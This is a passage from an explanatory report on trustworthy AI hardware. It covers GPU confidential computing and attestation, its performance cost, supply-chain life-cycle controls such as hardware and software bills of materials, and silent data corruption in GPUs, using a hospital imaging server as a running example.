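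The last step also requires a signed report from the host's Intel or AMD processor confirming that the virtual machine is intact. The verifier runs inside the virtual machine, so an operator who could alter the virtual machine could make the verifier approve anything, and the customer could not rely on what it reports about the GPU.

According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, attestation typically happens once, at startup, and adds no delay to later requests. The result describes the machine as it was at startup. The company white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the GPU's hardware is supposed to prevent firmware changes until the next reset.

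### What stays hidden while the model runs

Operators have long encrypted data on disks and networks, but a program has to decrypt data to use it. Confidential computing protects data during use by keeping it in memory that the hardware prevents the machine's operator from reading. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs can do this only with a host processor that supports Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. For AMD processors, Nertney and Mandakolathur recommend the newer SEV-SNP, which also protects against tampering with memory.

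The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's encrypted memory directly, so the virtual machine encrypts data with a key they share and places the encrypted data in a "bounce buffer", an area of ordinary memory that both can reach. The GPU copies the data and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. Each message carries a tag that reveals any alteration, and both sides count messages so that an attacker cannot resend an old one.

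On the H100, the weights are stored unencrypted in the GPU's high-bandwidth memory. A firewall on the chip blocks the host from accessing this memory, which is also hard to tap because it is inside the processor package. The GPU also limits the baseboard management controller (BMC) to basic health information.

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading all 4.2 million register addresses that the H100 exposes to its host. With confidential mode off, 7.94% returned a nonzero value, compared with 0.02% (1,042 addresses) with it on. The firewall works, but no public document explains what those remaining registers do or why they stay visible.

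The same team examined six paths that data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU. On the path for management commands, the contents were encrypted but most of the metadata was not, so a hostile operator could follow the progress of commands and perhaps reorder, repeat or drop them. On another path, the timing of transfers revealed something about their size. These leaks are fairly minor, since none exposes weights or prompts. A bigger gap concerns the path that CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system, uses to run the customer's programs. Gu and colleagues could reach no conclusion about it because much of that software is closed. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

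### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and has since extended it from single GPUs to whole racks.

| | Hopper | Blackwell | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host processor | Intel TDX or AMD SEV | Intel TDX or AMD SEV | NVIDIA's Vera |
| GPUs protected together | 1, or 8 with unencrypted links | up to 8 | 72 |
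| Link between processor and GPU | encrypted through bounce buffers | the same, or encrypted directly if the host supports it | encrypted directly |
| NVLink between GPUs | not encrypted in eight-GPU mode | encrypted | encrypted |

NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted on eight-GPU Hopper servers to improve performance. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) treats the unencrypted links and GPU memory as the H100's main security weaknesses and states that Blackwell fixes both. Nertney and Mandakolathur confirm that Blackwell encrypts NVLink but do not mention memory encryption, so the memory claim remains unconfirmed.

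Blackwell's protection was also limited to a single server. NVIDIA's GB200 racks use the Grace processor, which the company lists as not supporting confidential computing. A developer whose model needed all 72 GPUs in such a rack could not protect them as one machine.

Vera, Grace's successor, supports confidential computing. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the new rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, as one security domain of 72 GPUs and 36 processors, and attestation now also covers the network cards. Mujtaba reported in *The World's Top Cloud Providers Are Now Getting NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) that deliveries to large cloud providers were under way by June 2026. NVIDIA promises that the rack will run nearly as fast with protection as without it. The measurements below are from the two older generations.

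### What confidential mode costs

The most detailed figures come from Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran the same models on the same server, which had eight B200 GPUs, with confidential mode on and off. The table combines their results with those of two other tests.

| Workload | Hardware | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
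| Serving an 8-billion-weight model, standard software | 1 B200 | 34–39% |
| Serving a 72-billion-weight model, modified software | 1 B200 | median about 1%, at most 6.5% |
| Serving a 229-billion-weight model, answers of 2,048 tokens | 4 B200s | 1.5% |
| The same | 8 B200s | about 3% |
| The same, answers of 256 tokens | 8 B200s | 14% |
| Training | 8 B200s | 10–13% |
| Serving a 397-billion-weight model (NVIDIA) | B300 server | 1.0–7.5% |
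| Serving several models in turn, loading each when needed | 1 H100 | 31–41% |

The arithmetic runs at almost full speed. On one GPU, most of the slowdown comes from communication with the host. Each piece of work the host sent took 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. A test program that sent 181 pieces of work for every step of text generation slowed from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds per step. When the program recorded the whole step and replayed it with a single command, the slowdown fell to 4%.

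Asad and Grunseid estimate the time lost as the number of commands times 12 microseconds. For their test program, this gives 2.2 milliseconds, but the measured loss was 3.7 milliseconds. The estimate was closer for a real serving program, where it accounted for almost all of a 2.3-millisecond delay.

The 34–39% loss has a related cause. Serving software normally copies each new token back to the host while the GPU starts on the next one. Confidential mode makes the GPU wait for the copy, and modified software removes the wait. Comparing the first two rows of the table exaggerates the benefit, because they use different models and a fixed delay slows a larger model proportionally less. In a separate, more convincing comparison, the modification cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without confidential mode.

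When several GPUs work together, encrypting NVLink causes a performance loss that software cannot remove. Encryption reduces the bandwidth between GPUs by 10–18%, so the loss depends on how much data they exchange. Spreading the 229-billion-weight model over four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss, and the four GPUs still delivered 94% of the throughput of eight. Training, which requires constant exchanges, lost 10–13%, at least as much as checkpoints took in the earlier 16,000-GPU example. Asad and Grunseid measured the training loss within a single server and did not test traffic between servers.

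Loading a model is also much slower. In their tests, data moved from host to GPU at 3.5 to 10 gigabytes a second, compared with 51.6 without protection. Loading 140 gigabytes of weights would therefore take 14 to 40 seconds instead of less than three. The delay hardly matters if the model stays in memory for days, but it matters a great deal to an operator who keeps switching models. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) found that an H100 switching between models had 45–70% higher throughput without confidential mode, which is equivalent to the 31–41% loss in the table.

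Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai, and NVIDIA sells the chips, so both have reasons to prefer low figures for the performance loss. NVIDIA promises 98% of normal performance in its headline, but only two of the 14 throughput results on the same page reach that level, and the average loss is 3.9%. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) also found a fairly stable gap in throughput, although the larger of its two models reached its limit at a lower load with protection than without. For ordinary serving with up-to-date software, a loss of a few per cent seems right, and most companies with secrets to protect could accept it.

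Confidential mode also disables the GPU's performance counters and detailed profiling, because both could reveal what a customer is running. Engineers use these tools to find out why a job is slow, so disabling them makes the fault-tolerance engineers' work harder.

### What an attestation proves

A successful attestation is strong evidence that the report came from a GPU whose key NVIDIA has certified and not revoked, that the GPU started the firmware NVIDIA published, and that settings such as confidential mode match the approved values. A customer could not reliably learn any of this from the operator's own software.

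The hashes in a GPU's attestation report describe its firmware and settings, so a GPU with a defective multiplier produces the same report as a healthy one. The report is therefore not evidence that the chip calculates correctly. Encryption does not help either, since the tag on a message shows only that the result, right or wrong, arrived exactly as the GPU sent it.

A matching hash also does not mean that the firmware is secure, because NVIDIA's published version may contain bugs. The host processor is another weak point. Gu and colleagues cite a series of flaws that researchers have found in Intel's and AMD's protections. Anyone who takes over the virtual machine can also defeat the GPU's protection.

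The design does not try to guarantee availability. An operator can always cut the power or disconnect the network, and Nertney and Mandakolathur place such attacks out of scope. They also exclude "sophisticated physical attacks", though the design is meant to withstand simple ones, such as attaching a recording device to the cable between the processor and the GPU.

Attestation cannot show that the manufacturer is honest. NVIDIA installs the identity key, signs the firmware, publishes the correct hashes and runs the service that reports revoked certificates. If the company hid a back door in the firmware, or someone stole its signing keys, every check could still pass, and outsiders would have little chance of noticing. Gu and colleagues could not even establish which of two processors on the GPU performs the attestation, because an NVIDIA talk and the company's patents conflict on this point.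 Anchoring trust in the chip means that customers don't have to trust the cloud operator, but they must still trust the companies that designed and made the chip.

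## The view that trust must be managed from design to commercial use

Attestation leaves customers dependent on the companies that design and make the chip. Standards bodies, procurement agencies and publicly funded research programmes therefore want to control the risks much earlier. In their view, every organisation that handles a chip, from the company that designs it to the one that scraps it, should manage the risks of its own stage and give the next organisation evidence that it has done so.

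Governments have funded this work. Rama and colleagues mention ZEUS, a German programme for trustworthy electronics, and a five-year plan to invest $1.5 billion in the American chip industry, which DARPA, the US defence research agency, announced in 2017. Another German programme, VE-VIDES, partly funded their paper.

### Why early mistakes last

The central argument is that people at a later stage usually cannot remove a weakness introduced earlier. Software companies can release a patch overnight, but nobody can rewire a chip after it leaves the factory. The manufacturer can sometimes work around a flaw with new firmware or by switching off the affected feature, but otherwise has to replace the part. In *Workshop on Enhancing Security of Devices and Components Across the Supply Chain*, Rekhi, Kuhn and colleagues (2025) summarise a February 2024 NIST meeting of 98 people from government,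 industry, universities and standards organisations. They highlight the "vastly different costs" of fixing vulnerabilities in hardware and software, but give no figures.

Spare machines do not solve the problem, because every chip made from a flawed design has the same flaw. Rama and colleagues call such flaws systematic faults, and write that only better design or a better development process can prevent the failures these faults cause. Majority voting cut errors from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10,000 when three processors erred independently, but it helps less when they share a flaw. If a tenth of each processor's errors come from a shared design flaw, the majority is wrong about 12 times in 10,000, and the shared flaw accounts for 10 of those. Adding more processors of the same design would never bring the error rate below 10 in 10,000.

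Testing the finished chip has limits too, because it can miss a hardware Trojan, which is a malicious change to the chip's circuit made during design or manufacture. If the Trojan activates only when a particular 64-bit value passes through the chip, a tester checking a billion values a second would need about 585 years to try them all. Attestation would not reveal the Trojan either, because attestation does not cover the chip's circuits.

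The argument is weaker for damage from age or chance. A memory cell may wear out in its fourth year without anyone having made a mistake, and error correction and spare servers deal with such failures well. The life-cycle view is strongest for design errors, deliberate alterations and lost records. A company can easily record where a part came from when it buys it, but this may be impossible to find out ten years later.

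### Three ways to divide the subject

Managing trustworthiness requires first deciding what it includes. The Advisory Committee on Trustworthy Systems, which grew out of a British government cybersecurity programme, divides it into five facets: safety, reliability, availability, resilience and security. The committee complains of "stovepipes", meaning that specialists in each facet have their own literature and communities and resist a wider view. It wants a common set of measures that would meet most of the needs of all five facets, so that each group of specialists would have to add only a minor "top up".

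The same five facets underlie BSI's BS 10754-1, *Information technology. Systems trustworthiness* (2018), a British standard that replaced PAS 754, an earlier specification for trustworthy software. The standard is still current and specifies how an organisation should govern and manage its systems. It does not set technical limits such as the permitted error rate of a chip.

ISO/IEC TS 5723, the international vocabulary of trustworthiness, lists 15 characteristics, including all five British facets and others such as accuracy, privacy, transparency and accountability. The longer list is less likely to miss something, but many of its items overlap, and a chip designer would struggle to apply some of them, such as usability, to a component like a memory controller.

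Rama and colleagues wanted the shortest list that would still cover everyone who develops a chip. They settled on four attributes, one for each kind of engineer involved:

- **Correct functionality.** The chip carries out "the intended functionality and only the intended functionality". The second half of the definition rules out Trojans as well as mistakes.
- **Reliability.** The chip keeps doing this for its whole life, despite radiation and wear.
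- **Security.** Nobody can gain unauthorised access to the chip, manipulate it or interfere with it maliciously.
- **Functional safety.** If the chip does fail, the failure does not injure anyone.

They fit the ISO/IEC characteristics under these four, some under more than one. Availability, for example, belongs mainly to reliability but also to security, because an attacker can make data unavailable. The table applies the three schemes to problems that an AI server might have.

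| Problem | British facets | ISO/IEC | Rama and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A design error makes the GPU multiply some numbers wrongly | No clear place; reliability is closest | Accuracy | Correct functionality |
| No server is working when a request arrives | Availability | Availability | Reliability |
| An intruder copies patients' scans | Security | Privacy, security | Security |
| The chip company cannot say who approved a faulty circuit | No clear place | Accountability, transparency | Correct functionality, through the quality of development |

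The first row matters most for AI. A GPU that is always on, never crashes and resists every intruder could satisfy a casual reading of the five facets and still give wrong answers. The four attributes are the most useful of the three schemes for judging a chip because they put correct results first. The British list has the advantage for running a service because it names availability and resilience separately, and different people usually look after them. The committee's hope that specialists will need only a minor top-up seems optimistic, at least for safety, since Rama and colleagues cite up to 60% more effort to make a chip functionally safe.

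### The dispute over security

In all three schemes, security is one item among several. Rama and colleagues report that NIST and Germany's economics ministry instead consider it a prerequisite for trustworthiness. This affects decisions when goals conflict. For example, a hospital might postpone a security update for a week to keep its scanning software running. That could be reasonable if security is one item among several, but if it is a prerequisite, a server with a known vulnerability is untrustworthy for that week, however well it runs.

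The best argument for treating security as a prerequisite is that reliability figures, test results and safety analyses all describe the machine as its makers tested it. A worn-out fan can invalidate a reliability figure, but an intruder who replaces the firmware makes all of this evidence out of date at once and can falsify the logs that would have revealed the change.

However, a chip can withstand every attack and still calculate wrongly. Security also depends on the other attributes. Rama and colleagues note that random faults usually don't affect security unless they occur in the circuits that provide it, such as the root of trust or the encryption unit. Design errors can also create vulnerabilities, for example by letting a chip leak information about its secret keys. It therefore seems wrong to treat security as the foundation for all the other attributes. A buyer can reasonably reject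 a machine for a serious security failure alone, but should not take good security as a sign that the machine is reliable or accurate.

### One server and its five stages

Matthew Areno of Intel told the 2024 workshop that the industry had no standard list of the stages of a chip's life. He proposed seven: concept, development, integration, manufacturing, testing, provisioning and deployment. *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* (Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi, 2026) uses eight, including maintenance and end of life, which Areno's list omits. Those two stages matter to a hospital because it owns the machine during both.

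Suppose a hospital buys an eight-GPU server to run a model that looks for bleeding in brain scans. For each of five stages in following that server, the table lists who is responsible and what they should hand on.

| Stage | Responsible | Evidence for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The chip designer and its suppliers of ready-made circuits | Test results, a list of bought-in circuits, known flaws |
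| Manufacture | The chip factory, packaging and testing companies, the server maker | Factory test results, each chip's identity certificate, records of where each part was made |
| Procurement | The vendor and the hospital's purchasing department | Lists of hardware and software components, results of checks on delivery |
| Commercial use | The hospital's IT department, with the vendor supplying updates | A log of repairs, updates and attestations |
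| Disposal | The hospital and its recycling contractor | Proof of erasure, serial numbers of parts destroyed or resold |

### Design

Design of the hospital's GPUs began years before the hospital considered buying them. A large chip contains many finished circuit blocks that its designer bought from other companies. Rama and colleagues describe fitting these blocks together as a largely manual process, in which an engineer may choose an unsuitable block or misjudge the performance the chip needs. A purchased block, the design software or the libraries of standard circuits it uses may also contain a Trojan. Designers also work under time pressure. Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida told the 2024 workshop that they still have about six to nine months to bring a product to market, although chips have become more complicated.

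The main control is verification, which means testing a simulated chip before the real one is made. NIST estimates that verification accounts for over half the cost of a new design. Engineers cannot test every possible combination of settings, so NIST is looking at combinatorial testing, which covers every combination of a few settings at a time. A circuit with ten on/off settings has 1,024 possible combinations, but six well-chosen tests can cover all four on/off combinations for every pair of settings. NIST estimates that the method could cut the total cost of a new design by 10–20%. It works well for ordinary bugs, because most of them need only a few conditions to coincide, but it would be very unlikely to find a Trojan triggered by a single 64-bit value.

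Engineers prepare for deliberate attacks with threat modelling, which means listing what an attacker might want from the chip and how they could get it. Areno said Intel's teams each did this differently, which made exchanging results slow and difficult. Intel responded with a common tool that suggests likely weaknesses from a public catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration. Jason Oberg of the security company Cycuity pointed out that the catalogue has covered software since about 2006 but hardware only since about 2020. Hardware designers have therefore had much less time to learn from each other's mistakes.

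Some weaknesses cannot be measured accurately until they are expensive to fix. A chip's power consumption varies slightly with the numbers it processes, so an attacker who records it can sometimes work out a secret key. According to NIST, engineers can measure this leakage accurately only after manufacture, by collecting millions of recordings. The agency wants tools that estimate the leakage at each design step, so that the designer does not have to pay for a second version of the chip.

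The hospital cannot check any of this itself. If researchers discover in the server's third year that its GPUs leak keys in this way, and no firmware update reduces the leak, the hospital can only restrict who gets near the server or replace the GPUs.

NIST has proposed a secure development framework for chips, which it would base on its existing software framework and test in pilot projects. The software framework is itself under revision, and NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2 is Available for Public Comment* invited comments on a new draft until 30 January 2026. The chip framework is at an earlier stage, and NIST aimed to use a workshop to start a national discussion about what it should contain.

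### Manufacture

The finished design goes to a chip factory, and the chips then go to companies that package and test them, install their keys and build them into servers. During these steps, someone could alter the circuit, substitute a part or break into the factory's network. Stolen keys may be worse than a stolen design, because anyone who copied a GPU's identity key could build a fake that passed attestation.

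NIST's main contribution here is a profile for chip manufacturers. Its Cybersecurity Framework is a general list of security results for any organisation to aim for, and a profile picks out those that matter most to one industry. Lynn, Baks and colleagues (2025), who wrote *Cybersecurity Framework Version 2.0 Semiconductor Manufacturing Profile*, come mostly from companies that make chips or chip-making equipment, including Intel, Texas Instruments, ASML and Applied Materials. The profile covers the production line, ordinary office computers, and equipment and tooling, according to ExecutiveGov (2025). NIST published a first draft in February 2025 and took comments until the end of July, but *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, also from NIST, still described the profile as under development in mid-2026. The profile is voluntary. It should help a factory keep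 intruders out and production running, but the hospital can't use it to tell whether a particular GPU is genuine.

Designers who do not fully trust a factory can try to limit what it learns. In split manufacturing, one factory makes the transistors and another adds most of the wiring, so neither has the whole design. In logic locking, the designer adds circuits that keep the chip from working properly until someone loads a secret key, which the factory never receives. NIST notes that there is still no measure of how well some of these techniques work, so a company cannot tell whether they are worth the money.

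Lightman and colleagues report that participants in an April 2025 workshop, mostly from chip and design-software companies, made tracing their top goal for both the next year and 2028–2029. A second workshop in January 2026 brought in big customers, including Google, Microsoft and several carmakers. Participants broadly agreed that no company could solve the problem alone, but few wanted to replace their own tracking systems with a common one. They were willing to agree on standards and terminology but reluctant to share data that might help competitors.

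Tracing is becoming more urgent because chip companies increasingly combine several small chips, called chiplets, in one package, and these may come from different vendors. The hospital's GPUs already have this problem on a small scale, because each package contains stacks of memory as well as the processor. A record that lists only the company on the label would miss some of the most important parts.

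### Procurement

The hospital becomes involved when it asks for bids. By then, it can choose between servers but cannot change how they were designed or made. The server it buys might contain counterfeit parts or a part from a legally banned supplier, or someone might tamper with it during delivery. Counterfeits may be most likely among the cheaper components. NIST cites studies in which analogue circuits, which handle continuous signals such as voltages, were the most commonly counterfeited products. A server has many such circuits in its power supplies and sensors.

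One tool for this stage is a hardware bill of materials (HBOM), a structured list of the parts in a product and the companies behind them. The best-known format comes from a joint government and industry task force. CISA's *A Hardware Bill of Materials (HBOM) Framework for Supply Chain Risk Management* (2023), published by the US cybersecurity agency, has seven categories of information: the list itself, the names of the companies, their locations, the finished product, a description of each part, its technical details, and production data such as delivery times. Parts can contain other parts, each linked to the one above it. A much shortened list for the hospital's server might look like this, with invented companies and places:

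| Part | Belongs to | Supplier | Made in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | | Company A | Mexico |
| 8 GPUs | Server | Company B | Taiwan |
| Memory stacks | GPU | Company C | South Korea |
| 12 power supplies | Server | Company D | Shenzhen, China |
| Voltage controller | Power supply | Company E | Malaysia |

CISA suggests three uses for such a list. For compliance, the hospital or its vendor can check for suppliers that the law excludes. US law presumes that goods made even partly in China's Xinjiang region involve forced labour and bans their import, so knowing only the direct supplier may not be enough. For security, the hospital can look for parts with known flaws or from companies it distrusts. For availability, it can see how outside events would affect it. In CISA's example, businesses in Shenzhen close temporarily under China's zero-COVID policy. The hospital could search the table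 for "Shenzhen", find the power supplies, and order spares before they run out.

The list also shows that all twelve power supplies come from Company D and use the same controller from Company E, so a defect in that controller could stop all of them despite the redundancy. An engineer who assumed the supplies failed independently would greatly overestimate the server's availability. Reliability engineers could use HBOMs to find such shared parts even if nobody ever attacked a supply chain.

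An HBOM contains what the vendor reports, so it does not prove that the listed parts are the ones in the product. Using the framework is voluntary, and CISA acknowledges that different companies' lists are not yet fully compatible. An HBOM names the provider of each part's firmware but does not cover where the firmware came from. CISA recommends combining it with a software bill of materials (SBOM) and with questions about the vendor's own security.

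The hospital can check on delivery whether the machine matches its documentation. NIST's *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (SP 1800-34) describes a prototype in which the manufacturer records the components inside each machine, and the buyer uses ordinary commercial and open-source tools to compare that record with the components in the delivered machine. This check may not reveal every change to an altered part.

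The hospital should also write its expectations into the contract. Before it pays, it can ask for the HBOM, the SBOM, a promise of firmware updates for a stated number of years, and notice of any change of supplier. A single hospital has little bargaining power with a GPU manufacturer, so it may have to negotiate alongside other hospitals or rely on terms larger customers have already obtained.

A large customer such as the US military can demand detailed information about what goes into a product. Greenberg Traurig's *software bill of materials guidance for government contractors* (2025), a law firm's briefing, describes a July 2025 Pentagon memo on Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system. The memo requires vendors to list all their hardware, software, firmware and microelectronics, as well as chemicals and raw materials, and to ensure that components are genuine.

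### Commercial use

Once the server is running, the evidence that came with it starts to go out of date, because technicians replace parts, the vendor changes the firmware, and the hospital installs new versions of the model. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for AI-driven robots, states that evidence for one configuration "cannot be presumed valid after a material change". It also warns that parts that each passed their own tests may still not form a trustworthy system, because the assumptions behind the tests can conflict. In the hospital's case, the GPU supplier might assume that only trusted staff can reach the management network, while the IT department has connected that network to the rest of the building.

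An SBOM helps with the commonest change, a security update. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which agencies from more than a dozen countries co-signed in July, covers firmware as well as ordinary programs. Each component has a name, a version and a hash, and the author has to state openly what is unknown. Suppose the vendor announces a flaw in a small web server that runs on the machine's management controller, the BMC. The hospital could then proceed as follows:

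1. It searches the SBOM for the web server and finds that its version has the flaw.
2. It blocks outside access to the management network while it arranges a time for the update.
3. It sends scans to a backup server, or has radiologists read them without the model, and installs the update.
4. It asks the BMC for a signed report, if the BMC can produce one, and compares the hashes with the vendor's new list.
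5. It runs a fixed set of old scans through the model and checks that the answers match the earlier ones closely.
6. It records the change and keeps the new SBOM with the old one.

The fifth step has little to do with security, but only it could reveal that the update had affected the results. Security staff want to install an update the same day, while the people responsible for patient safety prefer to leave a working machine alone until they have tested the change.

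The hospital also needs to know that it is running the right model. In May, the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI and its partners in the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published guidance on software bills of materials (SBOMs) for AI. The guidance divides the information in an SBOM into seven groups, covering the SBOM itself, the system, its models, its datasets, its infrastructure, its security and its performance. The entry for each model includes a hash, which can be a hash of the weights. If the hospital calculates the same hash from the file it received, it has the file that the developer described. This check cannot detect a bit that later flips in the GPU's memory, because the flip does not change the file.

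Repairs affect the hardware list in the same way. If a GPU fails in the third year and is replaced, the original HBOM no longer describes the machine, because CISA's format records the parts at the time of sale. CISA says that buyers and vendors may need to update the HBOM, but leaves the method to future work. The hospital therefore has to keep its own log of serial numbers. It should treat the replacement like a new purchase, with its own papers and a new attestation, because a used or counterfeit part can easily be slipped in during a hurried repair.

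### Disposal

After five or six years the hospital replaces the server. The old server's GPU memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but the drives may still hold patients' scans, and the BMC stores passwords and network settings. Disposing of the drives is easier if the hospital has encrypted them since it installed the server, because it can then make them unreadable in seconds by destroying the keys. Otherwise it has to overwrite or shred each drive, and a drive that has already failed cannot be overwritten.

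The old GPUs also keep their identity keys, which the manufacturer has no reason to revoke, so they will still pass attestation for their next owner. The hospital should therefore remove them from its list of machines that may receive the key to the model's weights.

Discarded parts can return to the supply chain. Lightman and colleagues list re-marking among the threats, which means changing a chip's markings to sell it as something else, such as a newer or unused chip. If a worn chip enters another hospital's server this way, it becomes that hospital's procurement problem. The recycling contractor can reduce the risk by destroying the parts or selling them openly as used, and reporting their serial numbers in either case. Reporting helps only if buyers can look up the numbers, and the industry does not yet have a common system for this.

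### What exists for AI hardware

Almost everything the hospital has used so far is a general framework that happens to apply to AI servers.

| Framework | Written for | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BS 10754-1 | IT systems in general | Current British standard |
| ISO/IEC TS 5723 | Systems in general | Published vocabulary |
| Four attributes of Rama and colleagues | Chips in general | Research proposal |
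| NIST's manufacturing profile | Chip factories in general | Voluntary; still in draft |
| CISA's HBOM framework | Hardware in general | Voluntary; published in 2023 |
| CISA's minimum elements for SBOMs | Software in general, including firmware | Guidance; creates no new requirements |
| G7 guidance on SBOMs for AI | AI systems, mainly their models, data and software | Voluntary; open to revision |
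| *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* | AI-driven robots, including their hardware | Research proposal |

Only the last two were written for AI, and neither is mainly about the accelerators and servers in a data centre. The G7 guidance comes closest. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, its infrastructure section includes a link to an HBOM covering specialised AI hardware, if one exists. NIST's *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (2026), announced in September, lists AI hardware among the emerging technologies for which participants wanted guidance.

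General frameworks cover much of what a hospital needs, because a counterfeit voltage controller is the same problem in an AI server as in any other. They are weakest on questions specific to AI, such as how many wrong calculations a model can tolerate, or what a buyer should ask about 72 GPUs that work as a single machine.

HBOMs have an uncertain future in the United States. CISA now keeps its announcement of the 2023 framework in an archive of material that may no longer reflect current policy, but the Pentagon's memo and NIST's workshops suggest continued government interest. In January 2026, the workshop group, which includes members from government and the chip industry, set further development of HBOMs as a goal for 2028–2029. Elsewhere, India's cybersecurity agency has published guidelines that cover hardware lists, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to provide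 an SBOM for products with digital elements.

A more ambitious idea is to check hardware continuously at every stage and never trust a part just because of where it came from. NDIA's *Zero Trust for Hardware Supply Chains* (2021), a white paper from a US defence industry association, borrows this approach from network security, where each user and device gets only the access it has earned. The paper, some of whose authors work for chip companies, supports the idea but calls it "an unproven concept" for hardware, with unknown costs. It also points out that networks usually have many alternative routes, whereas chip supply chains often do not. A hospital that distrusts the only maker of a suitable GPU, for example, may have no other supplier.

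The evidence for the life-cycle view is mostly argument and expert opinion. Operators of large clusters can measure how much training time they recover by restarting jobs faster, but comparable figures for life-cycle controls, such as how many altered or counterfeit parts a bill of materials has kept out of servers, are hard to find. This is partly because a successful control prevents the incidents that could be counted. The lack of figures has practical consequences, since participants in the 2024 workshop said that engineers who notice security gaps find it hard to persuade managers to pay for closing them.

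The argument about design flaws is strong even without such figures, because neither spare machines nor attestation can fix a mistake that every chip shares. The case for detailed record-keeping is less certain. It depends on whether suppliers fill in the records honestly and whether anyone reads them.

How much of this happens may depend on money. The government and industry group at the January 2026 workshop noted that governments would have to show they were willing to enforce or reward adoption. NIST plans to build a prototype tracing system and will probably hold a workshop on its progress in spring 2027. The companies have not agreed on how to share the cost, but Lightman and colleagues expect that end customers, in this example the hospital, will most likely pay it.

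## Do silent hardware errors damage AI models?

Checkpoints, attestation and purchasing checks can all miss a GPU that miscalculates without reporting an error. Engineers disagree about how much the resulting wrong numbers harm a model.

Many expect training to absorb small errors. *LLM-PRISM* gives the usual reasons: training already involves a lot of randomness, software limits the size of each update, and one bad correction is outweighed by billions of good ones. Others point out that a faulty chip can repeat its error for weeks and that one wrong value can quickly spread to every GPU in the job. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of training at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, calls silent data corruption one of the most "challenging and devastating" failures there. Once a model is in use, the worry is that a user gets a wrong answer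 and nobody finds out.

### How a chip comes to miscalculate

*LLM-PRISM* lists three origins for lasting defects in chips. Some are manufacturing defects that the factory's tests missed. Others appear when a weak spot in the chip fails in the first months of use. The rest develop as years of current and heat degrade the chip's transistors and wiring.

Wear often slows a circuit before causing it to fail completely. The chip's clock allows each calculation a fixed time, and if a worn path takes slightly too long, the circuit stores whatever value is there when the time runs out. Only some numbers use the slow path, so the same GPU can do one multiplication correctly and the next incorrectly. Whether an error occurs also depends on temperature and on voltage, because a chip that runs with little voltage to spare has less spare time to finish each calculation.

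Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Tests before deployment found only 25% of the faults. Another 25% appeared within two months, 10% within six months and 40% after about a year. The manufacturer's analysis suggested that heavy use had gradually changed the electrical resistance of the arithmetic circuits.

ECC does not check arithmetic, so if an arithmetic unit computes 6 × 7 as 43, the memory stores 43 with valid check bits. Zheng and colleagues found no correlation between a GPU's count of ECC errors and its silent errors, and the GPU's temperature and clock speed also looked normal. ECC can also fail to correct errors in memory. Lei and colleagues traced one incident to a single flipped bit in a GPU's high-bandwidth memory that ECC should have repaired.

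### How often it happens

In 2021, Google and Meta both reported that some processors in their data centres silently gave wrong results. Tung and colleagues note that those reports were about ordinary CPUs. In 2023, Google's Gemini team estimated that silent corruption affected the models' training every week or two.

Lei and colleagues have since monitored 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance and found 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 GPUs, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. On 10,000 GPUs, that is about one every eight days, close to the Gemini estimate. Meta attributed six interruptions during the Llama 3 run to silent corruption, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours, but its figure includes only errors that stopped the job. Only three of the 18 ByteDance incidents caused a visible failure.

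Silent errors are rare compared with ordinary breakdowns, which interrupted Llama 3's training about once every 50,000 GPU-hours. Silent errors also come from a few bad chips. Every incident that Lei and colleagues detected recurred on the same GPU, sometimes within seconds and sometimes after days. As the operators removed the faulty GPUs, incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to five in the second.

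### What the wrong values look like

Researchers cannot easily obtain a GPU with a particular defect, so most experiments simulate one. Tung and colleagues simulated part of a data-centre GPU down to its individual logic gates, which took three million hours of simulator time. In each simulation, they fixed one point in the circuit permanently at 0 or 1 and ran one of 63 small test programs. About 25,000 simulations ended in silent corruption, and another 28,000 ended in a reported error or a hang.

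The silent cases produced 600 million wrong values. About 51% were zeros, and 48% were other ordinary-looking numbers. Only 1% were infinite or "not a number" (NaN), the code for an undefined result such as 0/0. Training software usually checks for infinite and NaN values.

In the ordinary-looking group, most errors changed several bits at once, and they hit fraction bits more often than exponent bits, so a flip like the one that turned a weight of 0.5 into 10^38 is possible but not typical. A defect in an arithmetic unit usually corrupted relatively few results, while one in the control circuits could corrupt 20–75% of a processor core's results.

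### Which faults fade and which last

In the forward pass of each training step, a model makes predictions from a batch of text. The software then calculates the loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are. In the backward pass, the software calculates the gradients, which an optimiser uses to adjust the weights.

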